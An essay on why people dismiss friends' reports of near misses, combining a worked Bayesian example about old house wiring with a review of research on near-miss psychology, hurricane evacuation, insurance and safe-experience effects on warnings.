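# Why people dismiss friends' reports of near misses, and what this means for responses to AI risk

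## When is it a mistake to ignore a friend's near miss?

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but didn't, largely by chance. People hear about many near misses from friends, such as a car that slid through a red light on ice, or a heater that filled a bedroom with fumes on the one night nobody slept there. The listener may face the same danger and know how to reduce it, yet still do nothing. Psychologists, economists and safety engineers have each studied parts of this behaviour. Companies and governments face a similar choice when a machine, a procedure or an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails dangerously without harming anyone. Because doing nothing can be the right choice, it helps to know when it is a mistake before asking why people make it.

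In a hypothetical case, a socket in a woman's living room smoulders and, by luck, goes out before the wall catches fire. She tells a friend whose house is the same age and has the same wiring. Rewiring his house would cost $5,000. He tells her she was lucky and leaves his wiring as it is.

### What counts as a near miss

Safety specialists differ over how close an event must come to disaster to count as a near miss. OSHwiki, the online reference work of the European Union's workplace safety agency, defines a near miss broadly, as an unplanned event that could have caused injury, illness or damage but did not. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) defines it more narrowly, as a chain of events that needed only one more event to produce an accident. It treats a near miss as a severe kind of *precursor*, its word for any event in the chain that leads to an accident.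 Under this definition, a socket smouldering next to dry timber is a near miss, but insulation cracking inside a wall is only a precursor.

Management researchers emphasize luck. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes near misses as events in which chance helped avert failure. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) adds that disaster must have been a real prospect. Both conditions are useful. If a circuit breaker, rather than luck, had protected the friend by cutting the current to her socket, she would have learned mainly that the breaker works.

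A *reported near miss* is one that a person knows about only from someone else. A *warning* is any information, received in time to act, that a danger exists or is larger than the person thought. A reported near miss is one kind of warning, and a recall notice from the maker of the sockets would be another. The *remedy* is the action that would reduce the danger, including the money, effort and stress it involves.

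### Three reasons for doing nothing

The homeowner may not believe the report. Perhaps his friend exaggerates, or perhaps she plugged three heaters into one socket and the wiring had little to do with it. He may believe the report and mean to call an electrician, but never do it. Or he may believe it, weigh it, and decide that the added safety isn't worth $5,000.

All three men look the same to an onlooker, since none has rewired his house, but they would respond differently if circumstances changed. If the price fell to $1,000, the man who had weighed the cost would probably rewire, while the man who keeps putting off the call would probably keep putting it off. A photograph of the scorched socket would give the disbeliever a reason to reconsider, but the other two already accept what it shows. Research on status quo bias (a preference for the current state beyond what its merits and the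 costs of switching justify) is mostly about people who accept that an alternative exists and stay put, so it explains little about a man who thinks his friend made the story up.

Only somebody who has worked out roughly what the remedy is worth can tell a reasonable refusal from an unreasonable one.

### The decision rule

The remedy is worth buying if the expected loss it avoids exceeds its full cost. That expected loss is the yearly chance of disaster, times the size of the loss, times the number of years the remedy works, times the share of the danger it removes.

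Suppose a fire would cost the homeowner $200,000 and rewiring would remove the danger completely for five years. We ignore any benefit after that because he may plan to sell. Removing each 0.1 percent of yearly risk then saves an expected $1,000 over the five years, so a $5,000 rewiring job breaks even at a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, or one fire in 200 years. He should rewire if the risk is higher than that, but can reasonably decline if it is lower.

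This calculation is crude because it leaves out the chance that somebody dies and treats a certain loss of $5,000 as equal to a one-in-forty chance of losing $200,000. A family without savings should give the larger loss more weight, while insurance has the opposite effect because it reduces what the family would lose. These factors change the 0.5 percent threshold but not the method, which still requires estimates of the yearly risk and of how much the friend's story should shift it.

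### A two-step model of the risk

For a house fire to happen, a dangerous event, such as a smouldering socket, has to occur and then turn into a disaster. If *r* is the rate of dangerous events per home per year, and *q* is the probability that a dangerous event becomes a disaster, the yearly risk is *r* times *q*.

Nuclear engineers make a similar split. *Precursor analysis*, as *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes it, starts from a model of the plant that includes the events that could set off an accident. When one of those events has happened, the analyst sets its probability to one and the probability of every other starting event to zero, then calculates the chance of damage to the reactor core. The result is *q* for that event, and it measures how much defence the plant had left. *The fair reward problem* (2019) uses the same figure to rank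 near misses, with a higher conditional probability meaning a closer miss, and notes that the nuclear industry has had few true accidents but hundreds of precursors that deserve attention. Analysts study precursors because of that imbalance. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, note that near-miss data can help analysts estimate accident frequencies accurately when there are few accidents to count, and they use simulations to compare several ways of doing so.

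A near miss should raise the homeowner's estimate of *r*, because dangerous events are probably more common than he thought. It should also lower his estimate of *q*, since this event did not become a fire and such events are perhaps a little less likely to do so than he thought. Whether the product rises or falls depends on which estimate changes more.

### Working the numbers

Before he hears the story, the homeowner has only a vague idea of *r*. A *Gamma distribution* with shape 1 and rate 50 is a convenient way to represent it. The distribution spreads his belief over all the possible values of *r*, and its average is the shape divided by the rate, which is 1/50, or 2 percent a year. This is equivalent to a record of one dangerous event in 50 home-years, where a home-year is one home observed for one year. To update the distribution, he adds new events to the shape and new home-years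 to the rate. *Conjunction Data Messages for Space Collision Behave as a Poisson Process* (2023) applies this rule to alerts about possible satellite collisions. It fits a starting distribution to a large set of past encounters, then updates it with the alerts from the single encounter of interest, and a few alerts are enough to move the estimate noticeably. The homeowner similarly starts with a general idea about old wiring and updates it with one friend's report.

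For *q*, the homeowner uses a *Beta distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a probability, with parameters 1 and 4. Its average is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, which means one fire in five dangerous events. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses Beta distributions for the chance that a component fails when it is needed. It starts by treating every probability as equally likely, which gives an average of one half, and then updates the estimate with the results of trials. Someone who started the same way and then heard of three smouldering sockets and no fires would arrive at the homeowner's Beta(1, 4).

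The starting risk is therefore 2 percent times 20 percent, or 0.40 percent a year. At that level, rewiring avoids an expected loss of $4,000, so it is not worth $5,000.

Then his friend tells him about her socket. If he counts her as one home observed for one year, the record for *r* becomes two events in 51 home-years, or 3.92 percent, and the record for *q* becomes one fire in six events, or 16.7 percent. Their product is 0.65 percent a year. This raises the expected loss avoided to about $6,540, so the homeowner should rewire.

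| What the homeowner knows | Estimate of *r* | Estimate of *q* | Yearly risk | Loss avoided over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond his starting view | 2.00% | 20.0% | 0.40% | $4,000 |
| One near miss, one home observed | 3.92% | 16.7% | 0.65% | $6,540 |
| One near miss, 30 homes observed | 2.50% | 16.7% | 0.42% | $4,170 |
| Two near misses, 30 homes observed | 3.75% | 14.3% | 0.54% | $5,360 |

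On these figures, ignoring the friend is a modest mistake, by a margin of about $1,540. If the homeowner would pay more than that to avoid a week of dust and strangers in the house, he can reasonably decline to rewire, since the stress of a remedy counts against it. He can also decline if rewiring would remove only three-quarters of the danger. But if he hears the story and believes it, he cannot defend leaving his estimate at 0.40 percent.

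Feeling reassured by the near miss would be even worse. In experiments, Tinsley and colleagues found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger. In the model, there is some reason for comfort because *q* falls by a sixth, but *r* nearly doubles.

### How many quiet homes stand behind the story?

The third row of the table describes a homeowner who knows 30 people with this wiring and would have heard if any of their sockets had smouldered in the past year. Only his friend's did. He has observed 30 home-years, so his record for *r* is two events in 80 home-years. The risk comes to 0.42 percent and the expected loss avoided to about $4,170, so declining is reasonable. His friend's socket was just as dangerous as before, but the result differs because the other 29 homes had no such incident.

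The story justifies rewiring if the count is 16 home-years or fewer, but not if it is 17 or more. The count should include the friend's own earlier years in her house, if the same wiring was there and gave no trouble. It should also include the homeowner's years in his house, unless he has already allowed for them in his starting view.

Few people keep such a count, and it is hard to keep because people don't call a friend to say that their sockets are working normally. A listener who hears about the one home in 30 can easily treat it as the only home he happened to check, which in this example makes the danger look 50% larger than it is. It would help him to ask how many people with the same wiring would have told him if something had gone wrong.

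Formal reporting systems have the same problem. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA-managed program to which pilots voluntarily report incidents. Pilots who file a report get limited immunity from punishment for any rule they broke. Some write only a few terse lines, apparently just to get the immunity, while others describe dangers at length with nothing to gain. The number of reports therefore depends on incentives and habits as well as on danger, and Tamuz warns that a change in the number does not reliably indicate a change in safety.

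Friends who report no near misses may still have had some. The National Academy of Engineering's *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (2004) reviews why people do not report near misses, and friends surely have other reasons, such as embarrassment over an overloaded socket or forgetting. Suppose the homeowner would hear of only a third of the near misses among the 30 homes, but of any fire. The homes with no reported near misses are then weaker evidence that the risk is low. He can no longer work out the two estimates separately and has to calculate the risk numerically. It comes to about 0.47 percent instead of 0.42, which is closer to the line but still below it.

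Selection affects *q* as well. The aviation system excludes accidents by rule, so its files can show how often flights nearly go wrong but not what share of dangerous events end in a crash. For that, analysts need accident records from elsewhere. Looking back from accidents misleads in the opposite direction. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) says that probably no serious accident has ever lacked a precursor, in some sense of the word. But this describes how often accidents have precursors, while *q* measures how often precursors lead to accidents. A person who confuses the two will overestimate the danger of precursors such as a warm plug.

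Reports of near misses can be useful even without a reliable count, if they are detailed enough. Tamuz recounts that analysts at the aviation reporting system noticed a pattern of skilled pilots almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. That detail was enough to show that the prescribed distance did not keep pilots safe. But the information did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American civil aviation, and nobody took corrective action until several accidents had happened.

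### When another near miss is no news

Suppose a danger has a long record, such as a kitchen hazard that produces a dangerous event about once a year in every home. The homeowner's view of *r* is Gamma(50, 50), which represents 50 events in 50 home-years. His view of *q* is Beta(1, 99), which represents one disaster in 100 events. The yearly risk is therefore 1.00 percent. A friend now reports one near miss in one home-year. The record for *r* becomes 51 events in 51 home-years, so that estimate doesn't change. The record for *q* becomes one disaster in 101 events, so the risk falls to 0.99 percent.

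For some hazards, a friend's near miss should make a listener very slightly less worried. He expected one event a year and heard of one, and the only new information is that it ended well. He may still have good reason to act on the hazard. If the loss and the remedy were the same as in the wiring case, the remedy would avoid an expected loss of about $10,000 before the story and about $9,900 after it, and he should have bought it already.

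One formula covers these cases. Let the old record contain *a* events in *b* home-years, and let the estimate of *q* rest on *n* outcomes. After one near miss in *T* further home-years,

new risk ÷ old risk = [(*a* + 1) ÷ *a*] × [*b* ÷ (*b* + *T*)] × [*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)].

For the wiring, this is 2 × 50/51 × 5/6, or about 1.63. The first bracket is large when the listener has little experience of such events. The second shrinks as the number of observed homes grows, and the third is close to one when the listener knows how such events usually end.

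The last bracket can lead people who start with the same estimate of the risk to respond differently to a friend's story. An electrician who has seen hundreds of smouldering sockets, and knows that a fifth of them start fires, will not revise *q* because of one more. Her estimate of the risk rises from 0.40 to 0.78 percent. Someone else might also put *q* at 20 percent, but only as a rough guess that he gives no more weight than a single observed outcome. One harmless event halves his *q*, and his estimate of the risk slips from 0.40 to 0.39 percent. Neither has reasoned badly. A safety officer who tells a near-miss story to alarm the staff may be assuming knowledge of *q* that the staff do not have.

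A long run of near misses without a catastrophe is evidence that they were not so close. Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely...*, considers years in which a global catastrophe threatens. Suppose the chance that such a year ends in catastrophe is either 50 percent or 5 percent. Twenty such years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely if the chance is 5 percent. In Grilo's calculation, the overall risk still tends to rise with the number of near misses, because each one is also evidence that dangerous years are common, but the rise levels off.

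The 30 homes behave in the same way. A second near miss among them in the same year raises the risk from 0.42 to 0.54 percent, which is enough to justify rewiring. Five near misses raise it to 0.75 percent and ten to 0.92 percent, but it never passes 1.25 percent, however many there are. Somebody who dismisses the second story "because nothing happened last time either" is mistaken, because a second near miss is a reason to worry more.

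### What the details of the story add

So far the homeowner has used only the fact that there was no fire, but real accounts contain more detail. Suppose his friend's electrician examined the wall and judged that a socket smouldering in that position would start a fire one time in three. With *r* at 3.92 percent, the risk is 1.31 percent, and rewiring would avoid an expected loss of about $13,070. If the electrician had instead found that a heat-resistant box surrounds every socket and that a fire would follow one time in twenty, the risk would be 0.20 percent and the expected loss avoided about $1,960. The gap between these figures is far larger than any difference that knowing only the outcome could make. The nuclear analysts also take *q* from a model of what could have followed, and they give little weight to the fact that the reactor survived.

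Without such details, the listener has to rely on general ratios, which are poor guides. A forum essay, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses in the field of global risks*, collects second-hand estimates ranging from roughly 100 to 3,000 near misses per accident, depending on the industry and on what each study counted. With *q* at one in 300, the yearly risk implied by the friend's story would be about 0.013 percent, and rewiring would avoid an expected loss of about $130. Anyone who takes a ratio from a source that defines near misses broadly and applies it to a socket that nearly burned a house down will badly underestimate the danger.

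The arithmetic also assumes that *r* and *q* are independent, so that learning about one tells him nothing about the other. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* argues that a safety system's chance of failing in normal conditions is almost certainly correlated with its chance of failing during an accident, because both depend on the same components. Old wiring is probably similar. Suppose the two houses have the same kind of installation, either a poor one, with *r* at 3 percent and *q* at 30 percent, or a sound one, with *r* at 1 percent and *q* at 10 percent, and the homeowner thinks the two equally likely. His average estimates are still 2 and 20 percent, but the average risk is now 0.50 percent, and it rises to 0.66 percent after his friend's near miss. His estimate of *q* also rises, from 20 to about 24 percent, because the smouldering makes the poor installation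 more likely, so the lucky ending reassured him only because he had assumed independence.

The story may also reveal a danger that the listener had never considered. *Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures* (2015), a paper from the Idaho National Laboratory, observes that earlier events can reveal a cause of accidents that nobody had recognised, or show that a known cause is more likely than people believed. A homeowner who did not know that old wiring could smoulder has no existing estimate of the risk. He needs to make one, and his friend's near miss is most of his evidence.

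### A doubtful story, or a different house

It is reasonable to account for doubts about a friend's story. Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the event happened as his friend described it, and that otherwise her story tells him nothing about the wiring. His risk is then halfway between 0.40 and 0.65 percent, or about 0.53 percent, and the expected loss avoided by rewiring is about $5,270. Rewiring is still worth the cost, and would be as long as he thought the story had more than a 39 percent chance of being right. Doubt should reduce a warning's effect on his estimate proportionally, so "she does tend to exaggerate" is a reason to revise the estimate by less, but it may not be enough to justify doing nothing.

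A difference between the houses works in much the same way. Engineers often have to learn about one plant from events at others. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014) propose hierarchical Bayesian analysis for such partly related data in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis of major accidents*. In this kind of model, each plant has its own accident rate, and the rates come from a common distribution. An event at one plant changes the estimate of that distribution, and so changes the estimates for the other plants too, though by less than for the plant where it happened. The more alike the plants are, the smaller this difference is.

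A rough estimate is enough for the homeowner. If he trusts the story completely but sees only a 35 percent chance that his house has the same fault, his risk is about 0.49 percent. Rewiring would then avoid an expected loss of $4,890, and he can decline to do it. If he is unsure about both the story and the shared fault, he multiplies the two probabilities, so 70 percent confidence in the story and a 50 percent chance of a shared fault give the same 35 percent.

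He could also have an electrician check for the fault before he decides whether to rewire. If an inspection could settle the question, there is a 35 percent chance that it would lead him to a remedy worth $1,540 more than it costs. He should therefore be willing to pay up to about $540 for the inspection. Believing that his house is probably different is a fair reason not to spend $5,000 on rewiring, but a weak reason not to spend $200 on an electrician's visit.

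He will seldom learn from experience that he got this wrong. At a risk of 0.65 percent a year, a house has about a 97 percent chance of going five years without a fire. Most people who should have rewired but didn't will therefore have no fire in that time, and they will be $5,000 better off than a neighbour who heeded the warning and rewired.

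## Why do near misses often make people feel safer?

The homeowner is right when he tells his friend that she was lucky, but he makes a mistake if he then takes the outcome as evidence that the wiring is safe. Her house is still standing and the only damage was a scorched socket, so her story can easily be mistaken for one in which things went well.

Psychologists call it *outcome bias* when people judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. Suppose two people drive home along the same road after four beers, and one of them hits a cyclist. Their decisions were equally bad, but most people will judge the driver who hit the cyclist much more harshly, and the other driver may conclude that he drives well after four beers. Near misses can lead to this error because a terrible decision can still have a good outcome. Madsen, who has studied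 near misses on unmanned NASA missions, told the trade publication Design World that people give too much weight to what happened and too little to what could have happened.

### Treating luck as success

Dillon and Tinsley tested whether people make this error when judging managers. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and rated only the failed manager differently.

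Outcomes carry some information about decisions, so an employer who knows little about how a manager works can reasonably take a successful project as a sign that she works well. But this is a weak defence of the ratings, because anyone who knows that chance saved a mission knows that the manager's choices didn't save it.

Dillon and Tinsley then studied what people do after a near miss. Participants who had information about a near miss chose a riskier course than those who had none, because the situation felt less risky to them. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this felt risk from statistical risk, the probability calculated from the data. They considered whether participants had simply revised their estimate of the probability, and concluded that felt risk had fallen even if their estimate had not. For example, a person can still believe that the chance of failure is one in five but become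 more willing to accept it.

If so, the near miss is changing the decision in a way that is inconsistent with the decision rule. Under that rule, someone should make the same choice as before if the price and their estimates of the danger and the remedy's benefits haven't changed.

### Hurricanes and flood insurance

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) tested whether householders make the same mistake. In their first study, participants decided whether to buy flood insurance, and those who had information about a near miss were less likely to buy it. This was true of both the general public and people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters, who might have been expected to know better. A Newswise press release calls the second group experts, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

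In the second study, researchers asked participants whether they would evacuate from a hurricane and varied the stated probability of damage. Near-miss information still had a strong effect. This result is more telling than the first, because participants who know the probability of damage have much less to infer from past storms. Dillon suggested in the press release that people may acknowledge the role of chance, but that good outcomes "may come to be seen as more of a sure thing."

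The participants may still have been reasonable. Someone who reads that a storm has a certain chance of causing damage, and that his house came through earlier storms, may think his house is sturdier than average. If a researcher then asks him for the probability of damage, he may repeat the number he was given without mentioning that he doubts it, so his answer doesn't prove that his belief stayed the same.

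In *Close encounters*, a later summary of this research for the disaster-prevention site PreventionWeb, Dillon says that near misses influence memory and so affect how people perceive the danger or the consequences, not how likely they think the event is. If so, participants had even less reason to feel safer, because a hurricane that turns away at the last moment doesn't show that a direct hit would be mild.

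Insurance experiments are a cleaner test of whether people respond to luck that carries no information. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) ran a web-based experiment in which participants made insurance choices over many periods. Participants were told the probability of a hurricane and the losses it would cause, and that neither would change, so a run of periods without a hurricane was no reason to drop cover. Most participants (63 percent) made choices consistent with expected utility theory, the standard economic account in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability.

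Wharton's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023) describes a ten-period experiment of this kind in which 31 percent of participants switched between being insured and uninsured at least once. Most of the uninsured people who were very unhappy after a loss bought insurance in the next period, although the risk had not changed.

Both experiments give reason for caution about how many people the near-miss effect applies to, although neither measures it, since a hurricane that does not occur is not a near miss. The near-miss studies compare groups, and a group may buy less insurance on average because a minority reacted strongly, even if most people in it hardly reacted.

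### Disasters that almost happened

Tinsley and colleagues found that whether a near miss reassures people depends on how they interpret it. People tend to be reassured by a *resilient near miss*, which they see as a disaster that did not happen, and alarmed by a *vulnerable near miss*, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. In the experiments, the resilient interpretation led to riskier decisions, such as not protecting against the hazard, while the vulnerable one countered this effect and encouraged people to take precautions.

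The researchers found the pattern in three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate for a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. It also held among people with different levels of real expertise in the hazards. This makes it harder to attribute the effect to a quirk of the hurricane scenario or to participants' ignorance.

Dillon holds that every near miss can be read as evidence either that the threat is serious or that it can be ignored. The friend could tell the story of her socket either way. "It went out by itself, and I only had to replace the cover" describes a resilient near miss, and "It was glowing, and the timber behind it was bone dry" describes a vulnerable one.

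The two versions of the socket story differ in their facts as well as their wording, so listeners may not be responding to the wording alone. Unlike the replaced cover, the dry timber is evidence of how easily a smouldering socket could become a fire. Dillon also describes vulnerable near misses as adding information, because they draw attention to the harm an event could have caused. A person who takes more precautions in response may be reasoning quite well. To show that wording has an effect by itself, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same facts in different words.

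For this reason, comparing responses to resilient and vulnerable near misses is a worse measure of how badly people reason than comparing people who learn of a resilient near miss with people who learn of no near miss, when both groups know the probability of damage. People who learn of the resilient near miss have learned only that somebody was lucky, yet they act as though the danger were smaller.

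### When the near miss arrives as a story

Two later hurricane experiments by the same researchers come closest to the homeowner's position. In the first, before asking participants how they would respond to a hurricane threat, the researchers told some about an earlier near miss with no negative consequences and others about one with conspicuous negative details. A third group heard about no near miss. Those who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to take protective measures than either of the other groups.

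They did worse than people who had heard nothing. If a friend's story works the same way, the homeowner could end up less inclined to rewire than if his friend had never mentioned the socket. The comparison is imperfect because the participants got their information from an experimenter, not from a friend whose honesty, judgment or tendency to exaggerate they could take into account.

The researchers also looked for the reason people responded this way. Participants' general willingness to take risks was about the same in every group, so the stories had not made them more daring. Their optimism did vary with the kind of near miss, and a statistical analysis indicated that it explained the link between the story and the decision. But the researchers controlled only the stories, not how optimistic people felt, so the results are consistent with optimism being the cause but don't establish it.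 A second experiment tested whether messages about the hazard's risk could offset the near miss's effect.

*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) offers a different explanation. Construal level theory distinguishes thinking about something concretely, with attention to its particulars, from thinking about it abstractly. Kirshner argues that concrete thinking leads people to neglect *base rates*, or how often that kind of event happens in general, because they focus on the particulars of the case at hand.

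Kirshner tested this in four studies. In the first, people who thought more abstractly were harsher on a project manager responsible for a near miss. In the second, Kirshner prompted some participants to think concretely and others abstractly, and the concrete thinkers rated the manager more highly. In the third, which covered personal decisions about natural disasters, Kirshner found evidence that the effect occurred because people neglected base rates. In the fourth, the time between the near miss and the decision also made a difference.

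The advice to pay attention to the details of a friend's story still holds for details that show what could have happened, such as how close the smouldering came to the timber. Knowing that this particular socket stopped smouldering can mislead people by distracting them from what they know about old wiring in general. Even a listener who remembers every detail of the evening may fail to ask what could have happened.

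Kirshner's work is valuable partly because it comes from outside the original group of researchers, though it extends their findings rather than just repeating them. No large direct replication of the hurricane experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the evidence for the basic effect still depends heavily on work by Dillon, Tinsley and their co-authors. The studies also don't show what happens when people tell each other about their near misses. Dillon leaves open which kind would dominate in a group where some members had had resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones.

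### What people do after real near misses

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a hazard, but *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who faced a real one. In late August 2019, forecasters expected Dorian to strike the east coast of Florida. Over five days, interviewers telephoned 871 residents of flood-prone areas in its expected path. The hurricane reached Category 5, the highest on the scale, but never made landfall in Florida. Several months later, the researchers surveyed 255 of the same households again.

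The survey measured four aspects of how people saw the risk of flooding at home: their worry, their concern about the consequences, the yearly probability they gave, and the repair cost they expected. All four fell after the storm missed, but only the fall in worry was statistically significant. Average worry fell from 2.6 to 2.4, with a p-value of 0.017, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 1.7 percent of the time. This is modest evidence, because testing more measures makes it more likely that at least one will pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. The strictest common correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

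On its face, the result resembles the laboratory finding, in that feelings shifted but the stated probability stayed roughly the same. In the interviews during the storm, people likewise reported more worry and concern in periods when the hurricane was strong, but their estimates of the yearly flood probability did not follow its wind speed. People could also recognise a risk without worrying much about it. About 80 percent of respondents put the yearly chance of a flood at their home at 1 in 100 or more, yet 59 percent disagreed that they were worried about one.

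But sensible people would worry less in the second survey, because the hurricane that was approaching during the first had gone. Nobody had asked these residents how worried they were before Dorian formed, so their worry may have risen with the storm and then returned to its usual level. To detect a near-miss effect, the researchers would have needed either that earlier measurement or a comparison group of similar people whom the storm had never threatened. de Wolf and colleagues also found a large fall in average risk aversion, from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale. They interpret this as a sign that people are more cautious during an emergency, which could also explain the fall in worry.

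The sample also limits how well the survey's results apply to Florida as a whole. Only 12 percent of the people approached took part, 49 percent of respondents were 65 or older, and 62 percent had a college degree, compared with 23 percent of the coastal population. The before-and-after comparison covers what people felt and believed, not whether they later bought less insurance or ignored the next evacuation order.

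An older study by Dow and Cutter, which Dillon recounts, looked at people's decisions in real evacuations. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dow and Cutter asked whether people who had evacuated needlessly for Bertha would refuse to leave for Fran. They found no such "cry wolf" effect, and the earlier evacuations played only a minor part in the later decisions. This doesn't refute the laboratory results, since losing faith in forecasters is different from believing that one's house can withstand a storm. But it suggests that a near miss may count for little in a real evacuation, when people have a new forecast, neighbours and official orders to consider.

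House prices suggest that a near miss can instead make people more wary. After a storm narrowly missed one county, the prices of homes in its flood zones fell by 19 percent relative to homes elsewhere in the county. Buyers may have seen pictures of the damage in places the storm hit, which is the kind of detail that makes a near miss alarming.

*Near-Miss Deterrence* reports a similar response to a very different danger, punishment for cheating. In two experiments with a total of 2,049 participants, people who cheated and narrowly escaped punishment cheated less afterward. The paper attributes this to their feeling that they had almost been punished, which is much like the vulnerable reading of a near miss. The cheaters knew that somebody was looking for them, which may have made it harder to treat the escape as proof of safety.

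### Why almost winning is different

In gambling research, a "near miss" is a loss that looks like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine. This is nearly the opposite of the friend's near miss with the socket, which ended well but was almost a disaster. Yong (2018), in *An Analysis of Behaviour on Near-miss Feedback in Slot-machine-like Contexts*, notes that "near wins" would be more accurate.

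The psychologist B.F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot encourages people to keep playing. Yong tested the idea on pigeons and humans with very simple slot machines, and found no evidence that near wins made either persist longer. In another experiment, people were indifferent to whether near wins occurred. Yong concludes that the effect is probably not real. That is a serious problem for theories of gambling, but it doesn't affect the hurricane experiments, because an effect of almost winning would not explain why people relax after almost losing a house.

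Some gambling tasks include near losses, in which a player narrowly avoids a large penalty. These are closer to a lucky escape, though the player usually risks only a small sum of money.

### Who had reason to feel safer?

The risk of a disaster has two parts: the rate of dangerous events, *r*, and the chance that one of them becomes a disaster, *q*. Whether a near miss should reassure someone depends on what they already know about *r* and *q*, and on the decision they face.

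When a person is deciding whether to evacuate, a hurricane is already on the way. Only *q* matters now, because *r*, how often hurricanes come, was the part of the calculation in which a near miss is bad news. If she has only a vague idea of *q*, she has some reason to feel safer after her house has come through a storm. For example, if she starts with the homeowner's view of *q*, three harmless storms lower her estimate from 20 to 12.5 percent. So a study that gave participants no probabilities and found them less willing to evacuate after a lucky escape would not have shown that they were irrational.

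Participants who were told the probability of damage had much less reason to relax. Like the experienced electrician, they could learn almost nothing about *q* from one more harmless event. Their best defence is that the stated figure might be an average over sturdy and flimsy houses. Suppose the figure is 20 percent because half of the houses have a 10 percent chance of damage and the other half have a 30 percent chance. A resident who doesn't know which kind she has should lower her estimate to about 19 percent after one harmless storm and about 16 percent after three. Such a small drop might change the mind of someone who was already close to staying, but it could hardly justify a strong effect across a whole group.

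Even this comfort is justified only if the storms reached the house. If they turned away at sea, they didn't test the roof. The resident has learned a little about how often forecast storms change course, but forecasters have seen many storms do so and should already have accounted for that in the probability they give her.

Flood insurance is different because it covers a year or more, so *r* matters again. If the buyer has little idea how often floods threaten his street, a near miss is mainly evidence that they do so more often than he thought, and he should want more insurance. If he has lived there for decades and expected an event of this kind, it should barely change his estimate. He has no good reason to buy much less in either case, so the insurance result in Dillon and colleagues is harder to excuse than a reluctance to evacuate after several storms in the same house.

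But the cheaters probably responded sensibly. Many would have had little idea how closely anyone was watching, and a close call suggested that they were more likely to be caught than they had assumed. House buyers may likewise have learned that storms could come closer to their county than they had realised.

The homeowner is more like the cheaters than like a participant who has read the official probability of hurricane damage, because he has only a rough idea of how often old wiring smoulders. A near miss should change that participant's level of worry by almost nothing, so feeling somewhat safer is a fairly small error. The homeowner should become more worried after hearing about his friend's near miss, so if it reassures him, his worry has changed in the wrong direction.

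## Why can a friend's warning count for less than one's own safe experience?

Suppose the homeowner has used the sockets in his house every day for ten years and never noticed anything wrong. His friend has told him about one bad evening, and he could easily feel that his ten years of experience should outweigh her story.

If he would certainly have noticed a smouldering socket, and hasn't already allowed for the ten years in his starting view, they add ten home-years without a dangerous event to his record. The rate of dangerous events then falls from 3.92 percent to 3.28 percent, or two in 61 home-years. His yearly risk of fire comes to 0.55 percent, and rewiring would avoid an expected loss of about $5,460, so he should still rewire.

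The order in which he learned these things doesn't change the total. Someone who hears the story in the week he moves in, and then has ten quiet years, also ends up with two events in 61 home-years. But the order may change how people respond, because safe experience could make a later warning less persuasive.

### Fifty safe rounds and a warning

In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) tested this with a game for real money. In each of 100 rounds, participants chose between two unmarked buttons. One always paid $0.10. The other usually paid $0.13, but each press had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 instead. The researchers warned some participants about the $15 loss before the first round and the others after round 50.

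The warning gave the exact probability, and the late version added that the danger had been there from the start. By round 51, both groups had received the warning and played 50 rounds.

In the first experiment, with 62 participants, those warned late took the risk more often in the second half than those warned early, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Participants also saw only the result of the button they had pressed, so those warned early, who pressed the risky button less, saw fewer of its good results. The researchers fixed this flaw in the second experiment by showing everyone the results of both buttons after every round. In the last 50 rounds, participants warned late took the risk in 80 percent of choices, compared with 53 percent for those warned early.

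The researchers had dropped the few people who incurred the $15 loss, which may have removed the biggest risk-takers. In a third experiment, they postponed any loss until the end of the game and kept all 46 participants. Those warned late took the risk in 71 percent of choices, compared with 46 percent for those warned early.

### How much can fifty safe rounds teach?

Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. The order of the factors doesn't change their product, so a participant who reasons this way should take as much risk after a late warning as after an early one.

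A participant might have doubted the warning after seeing only safe rounds, though these were very weak evidence against it. With a risk of 1 in 1,000, there is a 95 percent chance of seeing no loss in 50 rounds. Someone who first thought the warning was as likely to be false as true should still have given it a 49 percent chance of being true after those rounds. The people warned early had also seen 50 safe rounds, so this kind of doubt can't explain why the groups differed.

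The late warning may have surprised people and made them wonder what else the experimenters had kept from them. If this suspicion had any effect, it should have made them more cautious about the risky button, but they became less cautious than the others.

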